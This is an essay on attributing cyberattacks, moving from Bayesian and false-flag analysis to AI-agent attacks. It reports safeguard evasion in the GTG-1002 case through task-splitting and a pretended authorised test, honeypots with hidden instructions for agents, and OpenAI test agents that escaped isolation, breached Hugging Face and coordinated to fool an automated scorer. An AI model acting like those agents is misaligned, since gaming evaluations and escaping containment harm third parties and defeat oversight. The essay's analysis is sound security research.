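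On 13 July 2026 the British government and EU member states named the FSB's Centre 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The EU's statement came with what EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions.

### Comparing the explanations

An analyst who thinks of Sandworm first tends to notice evidence for Sandworm. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and discards evidence that fits them all equally well. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour, and asks how the result would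 change if an important piece of evidence were false.

For the Polish attack, the comparison might look like this:

| Evidence | Sandworm alone | Static Tundra alone | Static Tundra broke in, Sandworm wiped | Someone imitating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in used a network like Static Tundra's | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Doubtful |
| The wiping used that network too | Conflicts | Fits | Doubtful | Doubtful |
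| Static Tundra had no public record of destruction | Fits | Doubtful | Fits | Fits |
| The wiping resembled Sandworm's | Fits | Doubtful | Fits | Doubtful |
| Nobody disguised the wiping as ransomware | Doubtful | Fits | Doubtful | Fits |
| LazyWiper had no distinctive features | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last row does not help distinguish between the explanations. "Sandworm alone" fits the evidence worst. A hand-off from Static Tundra to Sandworm would explain why the break-in looked like one group's work and the wiping like another's. But CERT Polska found that the attackers also connected through the suspicious network to deploy their wipers, so Sandworm would have had to use Static Tundra's network as well as its access.

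The table is not enough to tell whether Static Tundra acted alone or there was a hand-off. Counting the cells that support each explanation would be a mistake, because the first two rows describe the same network and some clues are much stronger than others. A count also leaves out how likely each explanation was before anyone looked at the evidence.

Tests of the procedure have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the procedure or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all the steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Its most dependable benefit may be the written table, which lets colleagues see where they disagree with the analyst.

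### Calculating the odds

Probability theory offers a way to weigh clues as well as list them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers a clue, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the clue if the suspected group carried out the attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if someone else did.

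Suppose an analyst gives a group a 20 per cent chance of being responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. She then finds a wiper, which she expects to see in 60 per cent of comparable attacks by this group and 10 per cent of attacks by others. Because a wiper is six times as likely in an attack by this group, the odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. If the attackers also used Group Policy, and that clue taken alone is three times as likely in an attack by this group, the odds seem to rise to 18 to 4, or 82 per cent.

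But the two clues are not independent, because anyone who wants to wipe a whole Windows network has a good reason to use Group Policy. She should therefore compare how often this group and the others use it in wiper attacks. If the figures are 80 per cent and 60 per cent, the second ratio is only about 1.3. The odds become 8 to 4, a probability of 67 per cent. The other 15 percentage points in the earlier estimate came from counting much of the same evidence twice.

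Relying on several reports can also lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. ESET and Dragos reached similar conclusions, but if both relied mainly on the same malware, the second conclusion adds little to the first. Britain's agreement with CERT Polska strengthens the case only if Britain had evidence of its own. An analyst who raises the prior odds because a group tends to attack power plants should not then count the choice of a power plant as new evidence.

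Imitation weakens a clue in a different way, by making it more likely to appear when someone else is responsible. If a code feature appears in 80 per cent of a group's attacks and, by coincidence, in 2 per cent of other attacks, the ratio between those rates is 40, which is very strong evidence. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that any other attacker would copy the feature to frame the group, the chance of seeing it in someone else's attack rises to about 22 per cent and the ratio falls to 3.7. With a 50 per cent chance of copying, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio of 1 would make the clue worthless. If every other attacker copied the feature, the ratio would be 0.8, and finding it would be slight evidence that the group was not responsible.

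The same arithmetic shows how analysts could disagree about which group carried out the attack in Poland and still agree that Russia was behind it. Suppose two analysts both start with a 40 per cent chance that Sandworm did it, 20 per cent for Static Tundra, and 40 per cent for someone with no connection to the Russian state. The first examines only the malware and how it spread. She puts the chance of finding such evidence at 30 per cent if Sandworm did it, 5 per cent if Static Tundra did, and 2 per cent if someone else did. The second examines only the attackers' network, and puts the chances of finding that evidence at 2, 30 and 1 per cent, in the same order. Each analyst multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

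| Evidence considered | Sandworm | Static Tundra | Neither | Russian state in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Malware only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 94% |
| Network only | 11% | 83% | 6% | 94% |
| Both | 44% | 55% | 1% | 99% |

Two analysts are each fairly sure that a different group carried out the attack, but both put the chance that Russia was responsible at 94 per cent. When they share their evidence, they become less sure which group it was and more sure that Russia was responsible.

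All these numbers are invented, and the 99 per cent depends on generous assumptions. The calculation treats both clusters as certainly Russian, which other evidence has to establish. It leaves out the possibility of a joint operation, although that would also point to Russia. Most importantly, it treats the two sets of clues as independent, when someone who wanted to frame Russia might have faked both and could have used the published descriptions of Static Tundra's network to do so. Faking the network would still have taken much more work than copying some code.

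### Triton and the institute in Moscow

The Triton case shows how much the method can establish with good evidence. In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed the Triton malware on its safety controllers, the computers that shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous. Something went wrong and the controllers stopped the plant, which led investigators to the malware.

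The security firm FireEye published its findings in *TRITON Attribution* (2018). It concluded with high confidence that the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government laboratory in Moscow, had supported the intrusion. Several kinds of evidence led there:

- Someone had repeatedly tested the attackers' tools against antivirus programs, apparently to make them harder to detect. One tested file contained what looked like a personal nickname. FireEye connected it to a man in Moscow whose old social media profile described him as a professor at the institute.
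- An internet address registered to the institute had scanned targets and supported the intrusion. Someone had also used it to follow public reporting about Triton.
- The attackers' files contained traces of Cyrillic text, and their activity fitted a working day in Moscow.
- The institute had departments with experience in protecting critical infrastructure and developing weapons, so it plausibly had the necessary expertise.

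A forger could easily have added the Cyrillic text, but using the institute's address over a long period would have required access to its network, and inventing the nickname's history would have taken years. The clues also came from different places, so they were less likely to all be wrong for the same reason.

FireEye had no direct evidence that the institute wrote Triton itself, as opposed to other tools used in the same intrusion. It thought employees were unlikely to have acted without the institute's knowledge, because the activity had come from the institute's address for years. Later official action supported its conclusion. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and in 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer who worked there, though an indictment is an accusation and not a verdict.

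### The false flag at the Winter Olympics

A false flag is evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, a wiper called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' computer systems, including the Wi-Fi and the ticketing website. Researchers soon found apparent links to several countries. The security firm Intezer found code that it associated with Chinese groups, while other clues pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

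The best of these clues was the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside a Windows program. It lists the versions of the tools used. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware. Since few people know that the header exists, it looked like a trace that the attackers had forgotten to remove.

*The Devil's in the Rich Header* (Kaspersky, 2018) compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated that the programmer had used Visual C++ 6, which dates from 1998, but the code contained features from a much newer version. Normal programming would not produce this combination, so someone had copied the header from the Lazarus malware into the program. This was strong evidence that someone wanted North Korea blamed, although the header had at first seemed to be strong evidence of North Korea's involvement.

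Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (2019) recounts how Michael Matonis, then at FireEye, largely set aside the code of the wiper used in the attack. He started with an infected document connected to the attack and looked for others like it. He then traced the servers behind them until he reached a domain that had appeared in an FBI alert about intrusions into American state election systems in 2016. American prosecutors had blamed the GRU for those intrusions. In October 2020 they charged six GRU officers over a series of Sandworm attacks, including the one on the Olympics.

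The attackers had convincingly forged a clue that was easy to fake, but their servers still held older evidence that could be traced to them. Analysts know only about the false flags that someone has exposed, so this case doesn't show that false flags usually fail. An attack with a perfect forgery would still be recorded under the wrong name.

### Attribution by machine learning

Researchers have tried to automate the comparison, often with high scores. In *DeepAPT*, Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2017) trained a neural network on records of what 3,200 malware samples did when run in an isolated test environment. Analysts had attributed the samples to China or Russia. The network named the right country for 94.6 per cent of 1,000 new samples. These came from different malware families than the training samples, so the network could not succeed just by recognising an old family.

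If the network was equally accurate for China and Russia, its answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 17.5 in favour of the country it named. That is useful evidence only if there are no other suspects, because the network would have to attribute a North Korean wiper to either China or Russia.

Deliberate deception can defeat systems that identify programmers by their coding style. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code Using Adversarial Learning*, tested two such systems on code from 204 programmers. They wrote software that changed the code's style without changing what it did, and the systems' accuracy fell from over 88 per cent to 1 per cent. The software could also imitate a chosen programmer's style to shift the blame to that person. The code came from a programming competition and was not malware, but the experiment suggests that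 automating a false flag may be easier than automating its detection.

Language models work from written reports instead. *CTIBench* (Alam et al., 2024) removed the attackers' names from 50 published reports and asked models to supply them. The best models, including GPT-4, were right about half the time, and did considerably better when a related group also counted as acceptable. Newer models may well score higher, but a model may have read the original report during training and be remembering the answer rather than working it out. A human analyst had also already selected the relevant evidence, which is much of the work of attribution.

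In *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution Using LLMs and Embedding Models*, Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025) used GPT-4 only to extract the attackers' techniques from reports, then trained a separate program to predict the group. GPT-4's lists of techniques were noisy and differed considerably from those made by human analysts. The program's predictions still beat a simple baseline, but accusing a government would require greater accuracy.

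All of these systems that name groups or countries are trained on, or scored against, human analysts' earlier attributions. When those attributions are wrong or disputed, a high score means only that the system agrees with the analysts. The Polish attack would be an awkward test case because it has no single agreed culprit. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a catalogue that many researchers use for training and testing, describes the campaign as Russian and state-sponsored, but lists both the FSB-linked cluster and the GRU-linked one as possible culprits.

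## Telling whether AI ran the attack, and for whom

Analysts recognise a group largely by its habits, and an attack by AI agents may show fewer of them. Agents can write a new tool for each victim, and two unrelated attackers who use the same model may end up with similar tools.

An investigator who suspects AI agents has to find out whether they carried out the steps of the attack, which model they ran on, whose account or hardware they used, and who set the goal. Traces on the victim's network can suggest that agents were at work, and AI and cloud companies may be able to identify the model and the account. Even with both kinds of evidence, the investigator may not learn who set the goal.

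### Signs that agents leave with the victim

Suppose the water plant's firewall shows someone trying 300 passwords in a minute on the contractor's remote-access service. No person types that fast, so software must have sent the requests. It need not have been AI, since password-guessing scripts have worked at that speed for decades.

Unlike a simple script, an agent can read the reply. Suppose the service answers that it has moved to a new page and now requires user names that begin with the plant's site code. A script will normally keep trying the old page, while an agent can try the new one seconds later with user names in the right form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* describes attack frameworks (programs that coordinate several agents) that use the result of each attempt to adjust the next. A programmer could have prepared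 a script for the same message, but this is less likely the more specific the message is to the plant.

Most of the signs have an ordinary explanation too:

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of requests a minute | Software sent them | A scanner or password-guessing script |
| Many victims at once | The attacker has automated the work | A worm that repeats the same steps on every machine |
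| Code full of needless comments | A model wrote it | A person got the code from a chatbot and ran it himself |
| Connections from the plant to an AI company | Malware is asking a model what to do | An employee is using a chatbot |
| Instruction files for agents | Someone set up agents | An authorised security test, or planted files |
| Fast corrections that fit this site | An agent is reading the replies | A programmer foresaw the error |

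Investigators can learn more from comparing how several victims were attacked than from counting them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that worms follow the same steps on every machine, whereas AI agents can adapt as they go. If an attacker reaches the same goal by a different route at each victim, all within an hour, that suggests AI agents or a large team of people.

AI-generated code is weaker evidence that AI ran an attack than it seems. In May 2026 Google reported an exploit (code that uses a software flaw) that it believed someone had developed with AI. According to Positive Technologies' *Google* (2026), the code had redundant comments and data laid out in a style typical of the text that models learn from. These features suggest that AI wrote the exploit, but a person may have run it. At the water plant, code with these features might not even come from an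 intruder, since the contractor may use a chatbot to write his scripts.

Some malware queries a language model during the attack. LAMEHUG, which Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, got its commands this way, so a victim's firewall might record the connection to the model. If an AI agent runs on the attacker's own computer, the plant's operators can see only the commands that arrive.

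The files that best show whether AI ran an attack tend to be on the attackers' servers. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one such server, which Google found open to the internet. It held files called AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md and a folder called "memory". These suggest an AI agent, because an ordinary scanner doesn't use instructions in plain language. The server soon became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. An investigator still has to connect such a server to her own case, for example by finding the plant's data on it.

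For now, many attackers who use these frameworks make little effort to hide. Google says they give up stealth for speed, and it has written detection rules for one popular framework, ARTEX. Google also expects these attackers to become stealthier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think agents may stay below the thresholds that trigger alarms and blend in with the legitimate agents a company already runs. A slow, quiet intrusion is therefore not good evidence that a person ran it.

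### Decoys that detect agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer that nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building honeypots specifically to attract AI agents, because researchers know little about how malicious agents behave in real attacks.

In an early trial, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov hid instructions in the text that an ordinary decoy server sent back to visitors. A password-guessing script ignores such text, but a language model may obey it. A curious person might too, so the researchers also timed the replies, since a model can read and answer a message faster than a person can. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts and eight visitors that might have been AI agents.

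The count of eight is uncertain because the researchers could not be sure what these visitors were without the attackers' own records, and an agent that ignored the hidden text would have looked like an ordinary script. The trial also took place before the surge in attack frameworks that Google described in 2026, so it doesn't reliably show how common agents are now.

A decoy inside the plant would help more with a particular case. The utility could connect a fake PLC that controls nothing and hide instructions in its description. If a visitor follows those instructions within seconds and has just changed the settings on the real pump, the investigator has good evidence that an AI agent did both. If the visitor ignores them, the investigator learns much less, because developers train their models to resist hidden commands.

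### Accounts, payments and rented computers

An investigator can identify the model far more reliably from developer logs (an AI company's records of accounts, prompts, outputs and tool calls) than from traces at the plant. Suppose the firewall recorded an unusual command at 02:19:07. If an AI company finds that its model wrote the same command for a customer at 02:19:04, the investigator has probably found both the model and the account. The earlier prompts may also show what the customer wanted.

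Attackers' prompts can give an AI company evidence that no victim could supply. An Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST posed as students to get coding help from Gemini, Google's model. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the group asked for help with a script that contained its encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers. Google used these to disrupt the group's campaign.

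An account may also come with an e-mail address and a payment record, but these can belong to someone else. Criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and use the companies' access to AI models, in some cases running up bills of more than $100,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. They resell the access through underground shops, so a payment record may lead the investigator to another victim, and she would need the shop's records to find the buyer.

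Cloud records can help at that point. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief describes, someone used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account, switched on AI services, set up computers and asked for more graphics hardware to run models. Cloud providers can log the time, account and internet address of such steps. The records can also clear a victim whose account was used to attack others. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours while working from a victim's cloud account, so the traffic seemed to their other targets to come from that victim.

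One company's records may not show the whole attack. Help Net Security reports that one espionage group linked to China used a switching tool to send its requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Each developer would have only some of the requests, and a request to fix a bug in a login script can look harmless on its own.

Agent identifiers could add a trail where there is now almost none. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose attaching lasting credentials to an agent's traffic, which a utility could check cryptographically. The contractor's maintenance agent would present its credential when connecting to the plant, which would log it. An attacker would not register his own agent, so the main benefit would be that the investigator could quickly rule out registered agents and concentrate on traffic without a credential. A stolen credential would mislead her, much as a stolen password does.

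Model fingerprinting, or recognising a model from patterns in what it writes or does, could help an investigator work out which developer to ask for logs. Commands and comments left on the targeted plant's computers might suggest a model, though an attacker can edit them or mix the output of several models. Even a perfect match would not show which of the model's customers was involved.

These methods yield much less evidence when attackers run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on hardware they control. The developer has no account, payment or prompts to search. The prompts may still be on the attackers' own machines, but investigators have to find those machines first. If the attackers run the model on rented or hijacked computers, some cloud records may survive. ITPro reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, ran a local model in compromised cloud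 accounts during a campaign against American medical facilities.

Attackers sometimes keep using commercial models even when they could do without them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that criminal services advertised as independent models actually relied on commercial ones. So investigators should ask the large developers for records even when an attacker claims to run his own model.

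### Three cases

The evidence in three published cases differed greatly. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The security firms Dragos and Gambit analysed an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. In November 2026 Google described a system it calls exploit_agent.

| Case | Main evidence | Who did it | Stated confidence | What stayed unknown |
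|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | High | How much the agents did without help |
| Monterrey | Traces of what the models did during the intrusion | Nobody named | None, as nobody was named | Who the attacker was and whether he wanted to reach the pumps |
| exploit_agent | Files on an exposed server | Possibly a Russian speaker | No level in press accounts | Who ran it and how many victims it had |

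Anthropic said that GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and decided when to take the data. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into small tasks and presenting them as part of an authorised security test.

The specialists quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that Claude had taken part but disagreed about how much it had done alone. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought it was a hybrid operation, with people supervising the critical decisions. She noted that Claude had invented login details that people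 then had to correct, and thought existing scripts could have saved as much work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the individual attacks trivial but found it new and alarming that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting steps and decisions together. If agents carry out 900 of 1,000 steps, they have done 90 per cent of the work by that count, even if people made every important choice. The campaign would still be an AI-run attack, but it would be a borderline case if Claude did only half of the work. Anthropic was well placed to measure Claude's share, but outsiders cannot easily check its figure or its attribution to China because Anthropic holds the records.

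At Monterrey, investigators learned a lot about what the AI models did, but nothing about who was using them. The attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the models helped with scouting, stealing passwords and moving between office computers, and the attack tools included a 17,000-line program.

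Claude then found a server that connected the office network to the industrial equipment, though nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*. It classed the server as a high-value target, read the manufacturer's documentation and made lists of likely passwords. It ran two rounds of automated guesses, which all failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had breached the OT.

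This weakens a clue that analysts normally rely on. They would once have taken an attempt to get into a water utility's control system as a sign that someone wanted to interfere with the water supply. Here Claude suggested the target, and the attacker may have wanted only government data. If he never approved the attempt, it would be close to an attack that nobody ordered. An investigator would need his prompts, or his reaction to Claude's suggestion, to know whether he meant to interfere with the water supply.

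Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server that its operator had used to prepare attacks. The system compares widely used web software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that have not installed the update. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous pipelines in real attacks.

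The server also held data stolen from victims, apparently with a focus on French media, entertainment and education sites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that Google did not explicitly connect the stolen data to an exploit the system had generated. But Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age for *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. The server is strong evidence that someone built such a system and good evidence that they had victims, but the public evidence that the agents broke into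 those victims unaided is weaker.

The evidence about the operator is weaker still. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, one of which tells the user to put the keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file rather than in a chat. Google named no group or state. Information Age reports only that a Russian speaker may have developed or operated the system, which is more cautious than Otto's headline. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* doesn't treat the comments as reliable proof of where the operator came from.

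That caution is right, because people speak Russian in many countries and the operator may have obtained the system from someone else. A language model can also write comments in any language, which makes a false flag even easier to plant than it already was. The configuration file may be a better lead. If it still held keys to commercial models, the companies that issued them could look up the accounts.

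### From skill to state

Analysts have often treated an attack on industrial equipment as a sign of state involvement, because few others had the skill. Attackers used to need the equipment itself, or weeks with its manuals, before they could tamper with it. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that AI is reducing the time and expertise needed.

An attacker's skill is therefore weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of all state attacks on industrial equipment show a certain level of skill, and only 2 per cent of other attacks do. Observing that level of skill multiplies the odds that a state was responsible by 25. If AI raises the 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the multiplier falls to 2.5. How much the real figures have changed depends on what AI models can do.

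Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested this in October 2026. It gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a particular objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

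The open-weight result matters most for attribution, because an attacker can run such a model without leaving logs with its developer. The attacker can also try again after a failure, so at a success rate of 36 per cent, five independent attempts would produce at least one successful plan about 89 per cent of the time. In practice, a model may fail repeatedly on the same hard target, and an attacker without expertise might not recognise which plan would work.

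There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or tell whether an ordinary criminal could get access to the three best models. It also has a commercial interest in results that worry the owners of power stations and water plants. Above all, it tested only planning, and a plan can fail because of a password, as Claude's did at Monterrey. However, Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved the scores.

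Real attacks suggest that doing serious damage still depends on knowing the machinery. The security firm Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Among the handful that reached the machinery, the main difference was whether the intruder understood it well enough to break it, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). One intruder who understood the equipment forced open the valves of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors.

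Signs of AI don't rule out a state either, since a government with trained engineers may still use AI because it is faster. In August 2026 American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks on US water systems. Iranian hackers were among the suspects in those attacks.

The old inference is still somewhat useful when an attack depends on detailed knowledge of one plant. A model can explain how a type of PLC works, but it can't identify which valve protects a particular plant's compressors unless someone supplies that information or it finds the plant's records. The models in the Frenos tests received information about their targets. If an attack was tailored to a plant, investigators should therefore find out who had copies of the plant's drawings and whether anyone stole them.

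## Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated, and they got out. Investigators who trace an attack to an AI company's model usually look next for the customer who gave it the goal, but in this case there was no such customer. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts, and each had evidence that the others lacked.

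### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the attack from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as it would have for a human attacker, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

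Hugging Face matched its own logs with those the agents had left in an outside code sandbox, a computer set up for running untrusted programs. This allowed the company to recover about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents had encrypted many of the programs they sent, and Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help decipher them. Elastic reports that commercial models refused because their safety filters classified the evidence as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A utility that plans to use a commercial chatbot in its own investigation could have the same problem.

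Hugging Face could not tell from any of this what instructions the agents had received. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be working out what it could do. That describes the behaviour fairly, but a spy preparing for a later attack might behave the same way.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

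On 17 July, before either company knew that the intruder was OpenAI's own AI agent, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI describes how it found out. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on its research network, and staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI got in touch again, and the two companies found three matches:

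- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in.
- The name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the same outside storage account.

Each match could have arisen without OpenAI's agents. Someone else could have obtained the stolen credentials, a forger could have planted the server's name, and others could have used the storage account because its password had been exposed on the internet. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if all three explanations were true, and OpenAI could then check its records of what the agents had done. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

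The comparison took less than a day, but it came nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server. It rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July.

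OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate.

OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that the agents were its own, because the company had good reason to hope they weren't. But someone outside the company needed to check its statement that nobody had intended the attack, because that was the least damaging explanation for OpenAI.

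### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's side. A more independent check came from two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

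They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They received two main sets of records. One was a copy of a message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, that the agents had improvised on an internal server. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later checks suggested that these covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. To test whether this set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their senders. It found the exact action behind 93 and the probable sender of six more.

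Checking transcripts against the matching messages is a useful test for any investigator who depends on a company's records. A developer that withheld transcripts would have left visible gaps unless it had also removed those messages.

The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, accounted for the rest. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded the main model's training, OpenAI's own investigation and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where its report notes otherwise.

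There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view too readily. It did not catch them lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

### How METR inferred a motive

METR began with the agents' original instructions. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. The instructions stated that only the specified flaw counted and did not call for an attack on Hugging Face.

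Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they began looking for ways to fool it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting only the flags.

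About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR had its analysis agents label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain computers or credentials to share | 66 |
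| Look around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two reasons, so these counts alone can't show which reason mattered more. When METR asked for each agent's main reason, it was the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

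OpenAI's report emphasizes the agents' search for solutions more. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because agents that could already produce the flags had less need to steal them. The difference matters little for attribution, because on either account the agents were trying to get a better score and nobody had chosen Hugging Face as their target.

The investigation also found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the board during the wider effort to fool the scorer, and that others took over coordination once the attack on Hugging Face began. Analysts would normally take such leadership and division of labour as signs of a well-run human team.

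### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

METR bases much of its case on the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. Investigators of human attackers rarely have such a record. But the text can give a plausible account of the model's behaviour that leaves out what actually caused it.

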